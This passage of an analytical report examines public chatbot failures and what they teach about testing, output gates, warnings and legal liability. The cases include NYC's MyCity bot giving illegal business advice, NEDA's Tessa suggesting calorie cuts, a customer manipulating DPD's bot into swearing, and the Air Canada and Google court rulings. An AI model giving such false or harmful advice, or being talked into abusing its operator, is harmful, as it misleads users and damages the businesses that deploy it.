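New York City launched MyCity's chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. In March 2024, journalists at The Markup and THE CITY found that it told businesses they could take workers' tips and refuse cash, and told landlords they could reject tenants who paid with housing vouchers. The first two answers were wrong, and the third was wrong except in rare circumstances. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that the city kept the chatbot running.

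Better testing before launch could have caught the errors. The journalists found them by asking ordinary questions with known legal answers, which the city could have asked too. The city did some testing in 2023, but the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) says the city's technology office supplied only a one-page summary, which had too little detail to show what the tests covered. At a council hearing in October 2024, an official from the office could not say what testing preceded the launch, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy* (2024). He was not in charge of the chatbot and offered to ask the team.

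A grounding check might have helped less. The chatbot was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 city web pages for businesses. If none of them mentioned the law on accepting cash, a check against those pages could not have shown that the answer was false, though it could still have blocked the answer as unsupported.

Mayor Eric Adams defended the release by arguing that new technology has to be tried in real use, according to TechRadar's *Faulty AI that told people to break the law*. That argument supports running a pilot, but it is a weak reason to keep a chatbot open to the public after journalists have shown that it gives illegal advice. The city could have returned it to a small group of users who knew about the errors.

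The city also reviewed the chatbot's logs every week. The comptroller's auditors found that the August 2025 reports recorded no inconsistent answers, yet when the auditors asked the same question about business waste twice, the chatbot refused to answer the first time and gave a detailed answer the second. A reviewer who reads replies one at a time will miss this kind of fault, because finding it requires comparing answers to similar questions or asking the same question again.

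The technology office and the auditors also disagreed about accuracy and user ratings. The office put accuracy above 95%. The auditors divided by the number of questions asked, instead of the number of exchanges recorded, and got 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. Users asked more than 2,200 questions that July and August, but only 70 people rated the answers, 50 of them negatively. The office appeared to divide the negative ratings by all questions, which gives about 2%, while the auditors divided by the 70 ratings and got 71%.

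Neither figure shows how many users were dissatisfied. The share of answers that disappointed someone could be anywhere from about 2%, if everyone who gave no rating was happy, to about 99%, if they were all unhappy. Even a complete set of ratings would not measure accuracy, because users can be pleased with a wrong answer.

The technology office rejected all seven of the auditors' recommendations, including one to red-team the chatbot, which the office said it already did. The city had taken the chatbot down by February 4, 2026, after the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and listed it as a possible saving, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). A member of his transition team had seen the journalists' reports and suggested cutting it. Smart Cities Dive also reports that a state follow-up to a 2023 audit found the office had not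 completed its work on monitoring the accuracy of the city's AI.

### Tessa and DPD after their updates

Tessa was a chatbot offered by the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity that was closing its human-staffed helpline. In May 2023, a user published advice she said Tessa had given her, which included cutting 500 to 1,000 calories a day. This is common diet advice, but it can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. An abuse filter isn't designed to block such advice, and a grounding check could have passed it if the source was a general health article. A rule against calorie targets would probably have worked better, because NEDA knew who Tessa's users were likely to be.

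Researchers had designed Tessa as a scripted program and tested it in a clinical trial. Cass, the company that ran it, later added generative AI, and NEDA said it had not approved the change. The trial therefore provided little evidence about the version that gave the diet advice. NEDA could have required Cass to announce every change and repeat a set of tests before releasing it.

In January 2024, a British customer who could not get help with a missing parcel persuaded the delivery company DPD's chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how useless DPD was. DPD, too, blamed an update. An abuse filter could have caught the swearing, but it might have let the poem through if the language was clean. Stopping the poem would then have required a scope check like Uber's, which blocks messages outside the agent's job. A handoff to an employee would have been more useful to this customer, because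 neither check would have helped find the parcel.

Grok's hateful posts and GPT-4o's sycophancy also followed updates. The four public cases support DoorDash's practice of rerunning its tests after every edit to an agent's instructions, though they don't show how often updates cause failures.

### What the courts decided

Moffatt asked Air Canada for a partial refund, was refused, and took the claim to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal. The tribunal treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and negligently made a false or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that statement and lost money as a result. The tribunal found in Moffatt's favour on every point and awarded C$812.02, including interest and fees.

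Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is the tribunal's description of the argument, though press reports often attribute it to Air Canada. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site.

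The decision has limited legal force elsewhere. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) note in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* that it does not bind South African courts and that no reported case there has tested the question. They still think those courts could reason similarly.

The German case came from the publisher that Google's overview had wrongly linked to scams. On May 28, 2026, a regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google had argued that it was only displaying other people's information, as a search engine does. German law generally requires a search engine to act on linked content only after someone reports an obvious violation.

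The court decided that the overview was Google's own statement because it answered the search in its own words, organised the material and gave advice. Above all, it connected the publisher to other companies when none of the linked pages did. The court also noted that if Google were not responsible, the publisher would lack protection, because it could not sue the owners of the linked pages over a claim they had never made.

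Security Management reports that Google plans to appeal, and the ruling is not final. A Berlin court reached a different result on June 1 in a case about AI Overviews that recommended cheaper imitations of branded perfumes. It rejected the trademark and unfair-competition claims and declined to treat the text as Google's own commercial communication.

Lawyers disagree about how far the rulings conflict. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) sees markedly different views of a search engine's role. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) argues that the rulings are not necessarily contradictory, because the perfume overviews largely repeated the search results and linked each statement to a result. The second reading seems stronger, since the Munich court relied heavily on claims that appeared in no source. A retailer's agent that invents a returns policy is closer to the Munich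 case, and the retailer also has no third party to blame, because it writes its own policies.

The security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, quoted in *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026), say the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it, because otherwise companies could save money by replacing employees with AI and escape responsibility for its mistakes. Grünecker's lawyers warn that liability for every AI-written statement could encourage overly restrictive filtering. Both effects are plausible. If the retailer has to pay for false promises but not for good replies it withholds, it has a reason to set its gate's threshold lower than is best for customers.

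### Whether precautions and warnings mattered

Precautions were relevant to Moffatt's claim because the legal standard was reasonable care, but the tribunal mentioned no testing or review by Air Canada in its decision. The airline mainly argued that the correct rule appeared elsewhere on its site, and the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one page against another. A company with good test records might have a stronger defence, but the case did not resolve that question.

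In Munich, the publisher did not have to prove fault to get an order against Google, so a record of careful testing would not have been a defence once the court attributed the false statements to Google. Checking the complaint might still have kept the dispute out of court. The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on February 2, and Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form. They used the form, but a similar overview appeared on February 10, and on February 24 Google asked for more information.

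The court said Google could have compared the overview with its sources, and found that Google had not done so even after the complaint. The court also said that changing the overview since then was not enough, because the system might generate the same claims again. Google had not given the publisher a formal promise, backed by a penalty, not to repeat the claims. An output gate that blocks those specific claims could help a company keep such a promise, though reworded versions might still get through.

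Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a statement isn't acceptable just because a reader could disprove it. The overview made sense on its own and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link.

Neither case tested the effect of a prominent warning. The Munich court noted that the overview had none, and the Moffatt decision mentions no warning from the chatbot. Air Canada referred to its contract terms but did not produce them, so the tribunal could not decide whether they protected the airline. A clear warning might therefore matter in a future case, though the reasoning in both decisions suggests it would not always be enough.

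Warnings did not solve the MyCity chatbot's problems either. Before the journalists' investigation, the chatbot's page already carried a warning that it might produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". The city then added a more prominent notice telling users not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked whether the chatbot could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes.

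After the incident, Cursor began labelling its AI-written support emails. A label might have made customers doubt the invented policy, but it would not have explained why they were being logged out.

The size of Moffatt's award also shows that a single legal claim may do little to change a company's decisions. In the earlier example, reading every reply became worthwhile at $1,500 of damage, and reading only flagged replies at $17. The award was well below the first threshold, though well above the second. Most customers with a small loss never sue, so a company that counts only legal costs will spend too little on preventing harm.

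### Why public cases are a poor sample

A harmful reply becomes public only if someone notices it, keeps a record and shares it or makes a claim. Moffatt saved a screenshot and pursued the airline for 15 months. Another passenger given the same false answer might have accepted the airline's refusal or never applied for the discount.

Some failures are also easier to notice and more fun to share. Suppose 2% of the retailer's harmful replies contain swearing and the rest are polite but false, and a reply with swearing is 100 times as likely to become public as a polite one. Then about two-thirds of its public failures will involve swearing. A company that chose its controls based on these public failures would buy an abuse filter that could stop at most 2% of its harmful replies.

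Collections of incidents have the same problem. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* records the Cursor case, but not the support emails that nobody posted online. *RealHarm*, by Le Jeune and colleagues, collects 68 publicly documented failures. Over a third of them involved misinformation, but the share among all harmful replies may be very different.

Harmful replies that a gate blocks leave no public trace. Suppose 100 retailers like the one in the example have no gate, and another 100 have a gate that misses 5% of harmful replies. Each month, customers of the first group receive 100,000 harmful replies, and customers of the second receive 5,000. If each of these replies is equally likely to become public, 1 public case in 21 comes from a company with a gate. Someone who studied only the public cases would find that the gate failed in every case where the company had one, because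 the 95,000 replies that the gates blocked would not be among them.

Researchers could correct for this if they knew how many similar companies used a gate:

**harm with a gate relative to harm without = (public cases with a gate / public cases without) ÷ (companies with a gate / companies without)**

In the example, this gives (1/20) ÷ (100/100) = 5%, which matches the gate's miss rate. The calculation assumes the two groups of companies are otherwise alike, but companies that buy gates may also test more carefully.

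Six cases would be too few for this calculation even with the missing information. Suppose investigators found that none of the six operators had a gate and that half of all similar companies did. If the six were a random sample of public failures, the 95% upper bound on the share from companies with gates would still be 39%, so gates might reduce public failures by only about a third.
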